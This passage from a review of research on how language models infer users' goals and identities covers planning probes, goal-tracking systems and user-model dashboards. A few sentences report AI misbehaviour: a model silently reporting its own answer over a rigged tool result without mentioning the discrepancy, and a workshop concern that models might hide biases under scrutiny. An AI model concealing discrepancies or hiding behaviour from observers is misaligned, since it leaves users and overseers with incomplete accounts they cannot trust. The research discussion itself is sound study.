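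Longer plans were much weaker. When the researchers pushed the larger models towards a different rhyme, about 40% of the new lines ended in it, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. However, the words before the rhyme set it up no better than the original line's words did, so the models had planned the ending but little of the wording before it.

*What's the plan?* (2026) counts planning as successful if the intermediate words make the planned word more likely, and reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The amount of planning that researchers find in small models may therefore depend partly on how they measure it.

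None of this work connects the plan to an inference about the user, since the planned rhyme comes from the previous line. A small extension could test for a connection by giving the model the same first line in two conversations, one with a user who is evidently a child and one with a user who is evidently an adult. Each user would ask for a second line, and researchers would check whether the planned word differed before the model began to write. If it did, they could edit the model's representation of the user's age and see whether the planned word, and then the line, changed.

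### A key before a door

The rhyme experiments involve only a few words. Two studies of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, test something more like an ordinary subgoal by having the model move through a grid drawn in text. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a probe identified the model's next move 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned in writing and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Probes also predicted short sequences of moves better than chance. For sequences of five or more moves, predictions were more accurate from activations before the reasoning than after it, so some coarse information about the route seems to be present early.

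In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a grid in which the agent must collect a key before it can pass a locked door. Before the model reasoned, their probe determined with 100% accuracy whether the agent had the key, even in situations left out of training. This result is less impressive because the prompt states whether the agent has the key. The model also did not always act on correct information. In three examples, it reported that a wall blocked a direction but moved that way anyway.

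The researchers then tried to change the model's next move in several ways.

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with another move to the last 12 tokens of reasoning | The intended move in 3.6% of cases |
| Add a random direction of the same size | The same move in 3.6% of cases |
| Replace all activations at those 12 tokens with ones from another decision | The other decision's move in 20.8% of cases, at the best layer |
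| Add a sentence saying that the model's second choice is correct | That move in 62.5 to 100% of cases, depending on how sure the model was |
| Add a neutral sentence | A different move in 9.6% of cases |

They had chosen those 12 tokens because a readout there could predict how settled the model was on a move. Here too, being able to read something did not mean being able to change it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) builds this distinction into its definitions for rhyme. Being able to decode the coming rhyme at a site does not make it a "causally active planning site" unless replacing the activations there with ones from a run with another rhyme also redirects the output.

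Okcu and colleagues caution that the model may still use the information, since they tested only certain edits. They also edited the move, not the belief about the key, so they did not test whether an agent made to believe it lacked the key would go and fetch it. The strong effect of the added sentence suggests that, in models that reason in writing, the text may do much to keep a subgoal going from step to step. But these agents get their goal from the task, so they don't need to infer a user's purpose.

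### Giving the model the correct goal

Zhang and colleagues approached the problem from outside the network with StateForge, a system that keeps an explicit list of active requirements. After each user message, a second copy of the model, the tracker, updates the list. It removes any requirement the user has deleted or replaced, along with any conclusion it had recorded as depending on that requirement. In the Vienna case, removing the opera tickets should also remove the hotel near the opera house. The software then inserts the list between the old conversation and the newest message. A final check compares the answer with the required format and can trigger another attempt.

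They tested StateForge with Qwen3.5-122B on the 125 main IntentFlux tasks, at medium difficulty.

| What the model works from | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The conversation with its changes | 0.367 |
| The conversation with a rolling summary | 0.354 |
| The conversation in compacted form | 0.392 |
| The conversation plus StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation plus the correct final requirements | 0.549 |
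| The final requirements in one message | 0.778 |

StateForge raised the model's score by 0.100 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.171). Summaries and compaction made little difference, perhaps because a shorter history can still contain both the old value and the new one. The model scored 0.411 lower when the requirements changed over a conversation than when they came in a single message. StateForge recovered about a quarter of that loss, and even giving the model the correct final requirements recovered only 44%.

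An accurate reminder of the current goal just before the answer may be enough to produce StateForge's gain, without its list of requirements and dependencies. In a separate run, the full system scored 0.428, while two ordinary recaps with the same number of model calls and the same token budget scored 0.403 and 0.441. Neither differed significantly from the full system. A tracker with 9 billion parameters did about as well as the full-size one, but an untrained tracker with 2 billion scored only 0.156, far below the model's score with no tracker in the main experiment.

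Zhang and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter model to do the tracking in its own reasoning. Its score rose from 0.296 to 0.461 on conversations with changes but fell from 0.745 to 0.718 on single messages.

### Why the correct goal may not be enough

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an old requirement may already have led to conclusions, plans or choices that stay in the conversation after the requirement is gone. These can look consistent with the new goal. In the Vienna case, the correct final requirements would mention the clinic, the time and the budget, and a hotel near the opera house contradicts none of them. The assistant could meet every requirement and still book the wrong hotel because it had already chosen that hotel.

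Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a case in which Opus 4.6 relied more on an early conclusion than on later information. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate analysis found that it drew on this earlier result more strongly than on the tool's. The early conclusion was right in this case, but a model that relied on its early conclusions in the same way after the goal changed would make the mistake that Zhang and colleagues describe.

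Their experiment doesn't establish that this happened, because the conversation also still contained the superseded requirements themselves. The rejected proposals in Chen and colleagues' study show that models can act on a requirement merely because someone mentioned it. Even with a correct list, a model may still put a new value in the wrong place. Conversation length can explain little of the remaining 0.229 gap, since the model's performance fell far less in equally long conversations without changes.

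The gap also disappeared in the simulated deliveries and travel bookings. With the correct final requirements, the same model's partial-credit score was 0.764, compared with 0.697 when the goal didn't change. The share of tasks with full credit rose from 19% to 31%. If leftover plans did harm there, the correct goal offset it. One possible reason is that an agent with tools can look things up again instead of relying on its earlier conclusions.

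Researchers could help separate these explanations by deleting parts of the old conversation. They would supply the correct final requirements in every test, but remove either the assistant's earlier replies or the user's superseded requirements. If removing the replies closed most of the gap, the harm would come from what the assistant had concluded under the old goal. The software would need to recompute the activations from the shortened conversation so that the deleted replies no longer affected them.

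### Writing down goals and what depends on them

Deleting every conclusion that depended on an old requirement can remove some that still hold. The hotel near the opera house might also be the closest one to the clinic. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce StateMem, a memory system that flags dependent conclusions for rechecking instead of deleting them. It stores each fact or decision with links to the ones it came from. When one of them changes, a simple program follows the links and flags whatever depended on it. The language model then works out the current answer, taking the flags into account.

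The test includes conversations in which a derived value needs recalculating and others in which an old decision should stand. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, StateMem gave the up-to-date answer more often than the best alternative (36% vs. 21% of the time), but it was still wrong nearly two-thirds of the time.

Fan and colleagues also examined an existing memory test in which the prompt always contained the relevant facts. The model failed 36 of 306 questions, and language-model judges from two model families attributed 16 of those failures to out-of-date information. Human annotators attributed fewer failures to this cause, so 16 is probably too high. Still, some errors remained when the current facts were in the prompt, as they did when Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct goal.

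*Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (Tao, Tao and Wang, 2026) describes the design closest to a written list of subgoals. The agent begins each reply with a block of text that the user doesn't see. The block lists the user's aims, whether each is active, pending, completed or blocked, and which other aims each depends on. It also lists the constraints that any action must meet and any missing information, marked as something to ask the user, look up or work out. A separate store holds facts from the agent's tools. When a new fact violates a constraint, the software marks the affected aim as blocked.

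In one airline task, a customer wants to change a flight and check a bag. A tool then returns the fare class, basic economy, which doesn't allow changes. The software blocks the change and activates a different subgoal, to cancel and rebook, but keeps the requirement for a checked bag.

Across eight models, this design raised the average score on airline tasks by about 4 points out of 100 over an agent that had only the raw history. On tasks that combined several services, such as travel and restaurants, the gain was about 7 points. On a test with vague initial requests, GPT-4.1's score fell from 0.382 to 0.350 when the aims, missing information and constraints were removed. The agent without any of the additions scored 0.330. All the users in these tests were simulated.

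A written record like this makes subgoals easy to read and edit, so researchers could run a version of the three-part test without access to activations. They could change the recorded purpose of the Vienna trip from "medical" to "holiday" and see which aims the agent then listed and which hotel it searched for. Tao and colleagues removed whole parts of the record to measure their value, but did not make such edits. Researchers would need to check the search itself, because an agent could list "find a hotel near the clinic" and still look near the opera house, just as the agent in the grid walked into a wall it had correctly reported.

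## What happens when people can see and edit the assistant's picture of them?

In the experiments described so far, mostly researchers saw the readings. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* describes TalkTuner, a Harvard group's system for showing them to users. It runs Llama-2-Chat-13B behind an ordinary chat page and displays the readings in a panel to the left of the conversation.

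The panel covers age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and every attribute starts as "unknown". As the conversation goes on, the panel shows the most likely value for each, with a confidence between 0 and 100%, and a menu lists the other values. The readings come from probes trained on role-played conversations, so 90% confidence doesn't mean that nine in ten such readings are right.

When the user moves the pointer over a confidence bar, two arrows appear, one to pin the value at 100% and the other to pin it at 0%. After the user pins a value, the chatbot rewrites its answer. The value stays pinned until the user releases it.

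When a user pins "male", the software steers the model by a fixed amount along the control probe's direction for "male" and leaves the text of the conversation unchanged. The 100% figure describes the user's instruction, not a state of the model, because the network has no confidence setting that the software could turn up. The panel's readings come from a different direction, the reading probe's.

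### Nineteen people try the dashboard

Each of the 19 participants asked the chatbot for help with an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a holiday itinerary and an exercise plan. They did one task on a plain chat page, one with the panel, and one with the panel and its controls, thinking aloud as they worked. They rated the plain page and the version with controls on seven-point scales and gave an interview at the end. The researchers compared the readings with the age, gender and education that participants reported, but did not ask about socioeconomic status.

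Participants were significantly more willing to use the full version again than the plain page, and they wanted to see the user model (6.11 out of 7) and use the controls (6.00). Some of this enthusiasm may be for the novelty, since most participants came from science or technology and no version of the panel showed made-up readings for comparison.

Across all turns, the readings were right 58.6% of the time for women and 70.4% for men, and they improved little for women as conversations went on. The probe misclassified three of the six women who wrote more than four messages. One asked for camping ideas, and the panel showed her as a man with some schooling. Another got the same result after writing that she didn't own any dresses. The dashboard group acknowledges that the gap could be chance with so few people, but these mistakes look like stereotyping.

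Nearly half the participants found answers they considered biased. One man had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status towards "low", the chatbot planned eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. But each of them compared only two answers, and any such adjustment can change an answer's length. The researchers had already generated answers to 30 questions for both a male and a female user, so counting the details in those pairs would be a simple way to check whether male users get more detail.

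Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its picture of them was right. An accurate picture raised trust, and discovering stereotyped answers often lowered it. One woman got better answers when the chatbot treated her as a man, and said she was sad that the better settings didn't match her own profile. Seven people worried about privacy, including three who mentioned targeted advertising, and five were uncomfortable that the chatbot inferred their demographics at all. The woman who had set her gender to "male" still preferred seeing and adjusting the user model to having it work invisibly.

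### The Harvard account and the 2025 workshop

The researchers took the prototype to a 2025 workshop at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which Weaver (2025) describes in *Inside the Black Box*. Participants worried that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight and that a simple display can obscure a complex system. They also feared that malicious users could exploit dashboards and that models might start hiding their biases under scrutiny. Their proposals included testing on real conversations, giving people access to the traits inferred about them, and creating policy incentives for companies to open their models.

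Weaver's account differs from the research paper in two places. Weaver lists race among the attributes on the panel, but the paper does not. Weaver also reports that the chatbot became more accurate as it engaged with more users, but in the paper, accuracy rose over the course of a conversation. The second difference matters for privacy because a system that learned from each user would have to keep something about them, whereas TalkTuner's model does not change between users.

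Weaver also quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who imagines a car dealer's chatbot that works out during a friendly conversation how much the buyer is willing to spend. Zittrain wants operators to show people what their models "believe" about them and let people correct it. In his example the inference may well be correct, but the buyer's problem is that only the seller can see it.

### Displays of the assistant's own traits

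Larger studies of live displays come from the MIT Media Lab, but their displays show the assistant's traits instead of the user's. In the first, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people were asked to write instructions for a chatbot that gives emotional support. Some of them saw a circular chart that predicted how empathetic, sycophantic or formal the chatbot would be. The chart was computed from the model's activations at the end of the instructions and did not change during the conversation.

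People's own predictions differed systematically from the chart's on 11 of the 15 traits that could be compared, so they needed help with such predictions. Those who saw the chart rated it very helpful (5.98 out of 7). But they revised their instructions no more often than those who did not see it, ended up with similar chatbots, and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. They trusted the chatbot more at the end (5.60 against 5.13), but the change in trust over the conversation did not differ between the groups, so the chart may not have caused all of that gap.

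The same three researchers then tested a display that updates at every turn, in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*. For each of six traits they took *v*, the average activations in replies that show the trait minus the average in replies that show its opposite. The score for a turn is

*s* = (*a·v*) / ‖*v*‖²,

where *a* is the list of activations at the last token of the user's message. The software can therefore update the chart before the chatbot replies.

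All 246 participants first chatted for ten minutes without a chart. For a second conversation, the researchers randomly gave 81 people no chart, 85 a static chart computed from the chatbot's instructions, and 80 a live one. The live version also plotted a trait's history and marked the message that had caused the largest swing. Participants rated the six traits before and after chatting, and the researchers measured the error as

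error = √[ (1/6) Σ (rating − score)² ],

with ratings and scores both on a scale from −1 to 1.

Before the conversation, both chart groups saw the same chart while they filled in the ratings, and they made smaller errors than the group without one. Afterwards, people with either chart were still more accurate, by about 0.36 standard deviations. On the main measure, which compared ratings with the average score over the conversation, people with the live chart were more accurate than those with the static one by 0.32 standard deviations. When the researchers used the score at the last turn instead, the live chart had no significant advantage. Having a chart helped mostly in conversations with a chatbot set up for role-play, whose traits were harder to judge.

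People without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, but people with a chart did not. This finding does not depend on the scores.

The error measure compares people's ratings with the same activation scores the chart displays, so a person who remembered the live chart well would do well even if the chart were wrong about the chatbot. The researchers reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation and could not just copy one reading. That is true, but it shows that people can absorb a changing display, not that the display is correct.

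Participant P224, for example, asked for advice on making friends, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The empathy score was negative at every turn and averaged −0.38, so the study counted the rating as a large error. If independent readers had also found the replies kind, the error would seem to be in the chart rather than in P224's rating. The researchers had checked their scores against trait levels written into the chatbot's instructions, but not against readers' ratings of its replies.

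The MIT result is indirect evidence about displays of the user model. It suggests that ordinary people can follow a live reading and that an outdated one can mislead them. A display about the user is easier to check in one respect, because users know their own age. But they still can't tell from this whether the assistant is acting on the age shown.

### Pins that outlive their reason

Suppose a mother asks about dinosaurs, the panel shows "child", and she pins "adult". Suppose also, using invented numbers, that conversations with children average −4 along the pinned direction, conversations with adults average +4, and the pin adds 8.

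| Who is writing, and about what | Position without the pin | Position with the pin |
|---|---|---|
| The mother, about dinosaurs | −4 | +4 |
| The mother, about her mortgage | +4 | +12 |
| Her son, about dinosaurs | −4 | +4 |

The pin corrects the assistant's first reading of her. When she asks about her mortgage, the same push moves the activations far beyond those of a typical adult, although she is still the user. When her son takes over, the assistant answers him as an adult.

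Software could avoid the overshoot by moving the activations to a chosen position *c* instead of adding a fixed amount:

*h′* = *h* + (*c* − *h·v*)*v*.

Here *v* has length 1. With *c* = 4, the position is always +4, and the mortgage question needs no push. This doesn't help the son. The software would have to detect that he had arrived, or ask whether he had.

A pin can also hide the evidence that it is out of date. If the panel shows only the pinned value, nobody sees that the new messages suggest the user is a child. The software could run the model a second time without the push and display that reading next to the pin. This reading would still be imperfect, because the conversation includes the replies that the assistant addressed to an adult under the pin.

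Letting pins expire seems sensible, but when they should expire depends on what the user pinned. A pinned age should last through a new task but expire when a new person arrives. A preference for cheap options should usually expire with the task, even if the same person stays. TalkTuner has no budget setting, so someone planning a cheap holiday might set socioeconomic status to "lower" and forget to change it back. One participant noticed that changing education or socioeconomic status made answers much shorter, so the forgotten pin could also affect the answer to their next question, about a medical test or a tenancy agreement. None of the studies here followed a pin through a change of user or goal, but the MIT study found the equivalent problem with a static chart. The chart showed participant P146 a mildly empathetic chatbot and didn't update when the score became clearly unempathetic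 after a switch to personal finance. P146 noticed the mismatch from the replies.

### A display that changes too easily

Three TalkTuner participants noticed that the user model changed frequently and that it lost what they had told the chatbot at the start. According to Weaver, mentioning a transistor radio might be enough to change the age reading to "older adult".

Averaging steadies the display. Suppose the panel shows 70% of its previous value plus 30% of the newest reading. If it shows 0.95 for "child" and a joke produces a reading of 0.05, it falls only to 0.68. If a different person really has taken over, a second reading of 0.05 brings it to 0.49, so the display takes two messages to switch.

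But if the assistant's answers change with every brief shift in its reading of the user, a smoothed panel shows less accurately what the assistant is assuming, even though it estimates the person better. A user who wants to know why the last answer was strange needs the raw reading. The MIT display handles this well by showing the current value beside its history, so people can trace a swing to the message that caused it.

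### Correct readings that people don't want shown

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), 18 regular ChatGPT users examined inferences drawn from their own chat histories and rated 215 of them. A separate language model made the inferences from the chat text, so they don't show what ChatGPT held in its activations. Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences they judged wrong and 15 they judged accurate. About half the inferences were chosen because the software had scored them as especially sensitive, so both kinds were probably more common in this sample than among inferences in general.

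One accurate inference concerned legal records related to a participant's gender identity. Since there was nothing to correct, the participant would need a way to hide the inference, stop the assistant from using it, or keep it from being shared elsewhere.

This is worse when a second person joins the conversation. If a daughter borrows her father's laptop mid-conversation, a panel like TalkTuner's shows her the assistant's estimate of his income. Hiding sensitive attributes until the user asks for them would reduce the risk, though the daughter could ask too. Monteiro and colleagues also found the reverse case, where the software attributed to a participant something another user of a shared account had written.

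### Should people see these inferences?

The first reason to show users an assistant's inferences about them is that it makes those inferences anyway. Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that users should know when a model infers their identity and should control whether and how this affects its answers. Without the panel, the man whom the chatbot kept offering dresses could tell that something was wrong but could only guess why. By comparing answers under different settings, participants also found unequal treatment that they would not have seen from their own answers alone.

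Critics can reply that the panel may be convincing but wrong. A reading may reflect only the user's wording, as the text-only baselines suggested, and have little to do with the answer. Showing it as a percentage makes it look more exact than it is. People do defer to such displays. In the MIT study, participant P234 used the static chart to guide the ratings and hardly changed them after the conversation, although the chatbot's sycophancy score had moved far towards honesty. Labelling the readings as estimates may help a little. It would be better to show an attribute only if changing it changes the answer to the user's question, which the software could test by answering twice. That would roughly double the computation for each answer, and the test would also need a random push for comparison.

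Seeing the assistant's picture of them can also make people feel profiled. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues were generally more curious than distressed, with an average comfort of 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were least comfortable with inferences they found both surprising and intrusive, which averaged 1.74 for comfort, compared with 3.17 for those that were intrusive but expected. This favours showing inferences early and with the messages behind them, so that they surprise people less. Some people would still prefer that the assistant did not infer these things at all.

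Comfort also depended on who used the inference. It averaged 3.75 when the chat platform itself used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools acted on it. Pins could make this concern more serious, because a guess that someone has a low income is worth more to an advertiser once the person has confirmed it by clicking. The dashboard group points out that pinning, unlike typing, leaves no personal details in the chat history. But a company could still log the click, so the protection depends on the company's policy.

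The hardest objection to answer seems to be that controls leave users to fix the unfairness themselves. The woman who got better answers as a "man" had found a workaround, but everyone who didn't think to try it kept getting the worse answers. One participant also noted that poor people might dislike having to mark themselves as poor. These problems are a good reason for developers to run the same comparisons before release, but a weaker reason to withhold the panel, because without it the woman would not have known she was getting worse answers.

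### Asking, or writing the goal down

An assistant can ask, "Are you still planning this for your father?" The answer gives it the truth about the person, which no probe can guarantee, and asking works for a new goal as well as a new user. But it takes an extra message and some of the user's patience, and it doesn't reveal what the assistant had been assuming. Nor does stating a fact ensure that the assistant acts on it, as the conversations with clashing stereotypes showed. Five TalkTuner participants compared the controls with writing such facts into a prompt and preferred the controls, one because they were tired of repeatedly typing the same information.

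Asking the model what it assumes about a user is less reliable for sensitive attributes. When the dashboard group asked Llama-2-Chat for the user's gender in an ordinary message, it declined to answer in 88% of conversations and answered correctly in 10%. When they made it continue from "I think the gender of this user is", it answered correctly in 86%. In one example, the middle layers favoured the correct gender, but the last two layers replaced it with a refusal.

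Models may more readily state their guesses about what the user wants. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) prompted models to write their top three guesses about a user. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the guesses about people seeking personal advice. Yet the researchers found that people want objective information from an AI more often than from another person asked the same question. If an assistant wrote "You seem to want reassurance" above its advice, the user could disagree. GPT-4o was the highest-rated model. Annotators picked the best of its three guesses and rated it 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy on average, but they were judging from the message and had not written it themselves.

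*OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) goes further by adding a written list of the user's goals to a chat page. A second language model writes the list, merges or replaces goals after each message, and marks whether the latest reply confirms, contradicts or ignores each one. Users can lock a goal, mark it complete or restore an old one. In a study with 20 people, half used this page and half used a plainer one to write an article for two bosses with conflicting demands. Those with the full page reported lower mental demand and tried more ways of getting the chatbot to cooperate.

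Participants also tended to agree with the page's assessments of the replies, even though they rated that part of the system the least accurate, at 2.9 out of 5. Some had good reason to, such as a participant who changed an answer after reading evidence they had missed. Another described fighting the system over what they wanted from their own article. Users can evidently trust a written display too much as well, but its mistakes are easier to dispute, because users can compare a goal such as "use formal language" with the reply on the screen. The study used six fixed goals, and the researchers had switched off the controls for editing them, so it did not test whether the list stays accurate when users change their minds.

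When a user's goals change, a short written list still looks like the better first choice. It needs no access to activations, and in earlier tests an accurate recap shortly before the answer helped. TalkTuner's panel is more useful for assumptions that neither the user nor the assistant has stated, such as the one behind the dresses.

Even with a list or a pin, the old request stays in the conversation, where it can still mislead the model. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) proposes letting users edit the conversation itself. In its survey of 17 people, 6 already edited an earlier message directly when they wanted to change it and the chatbot allowed it. The laptop buyer could go back and replace $900 with $1,200. The model would then no longer process the old figure, provided that the software also removed the replies that repeat it.
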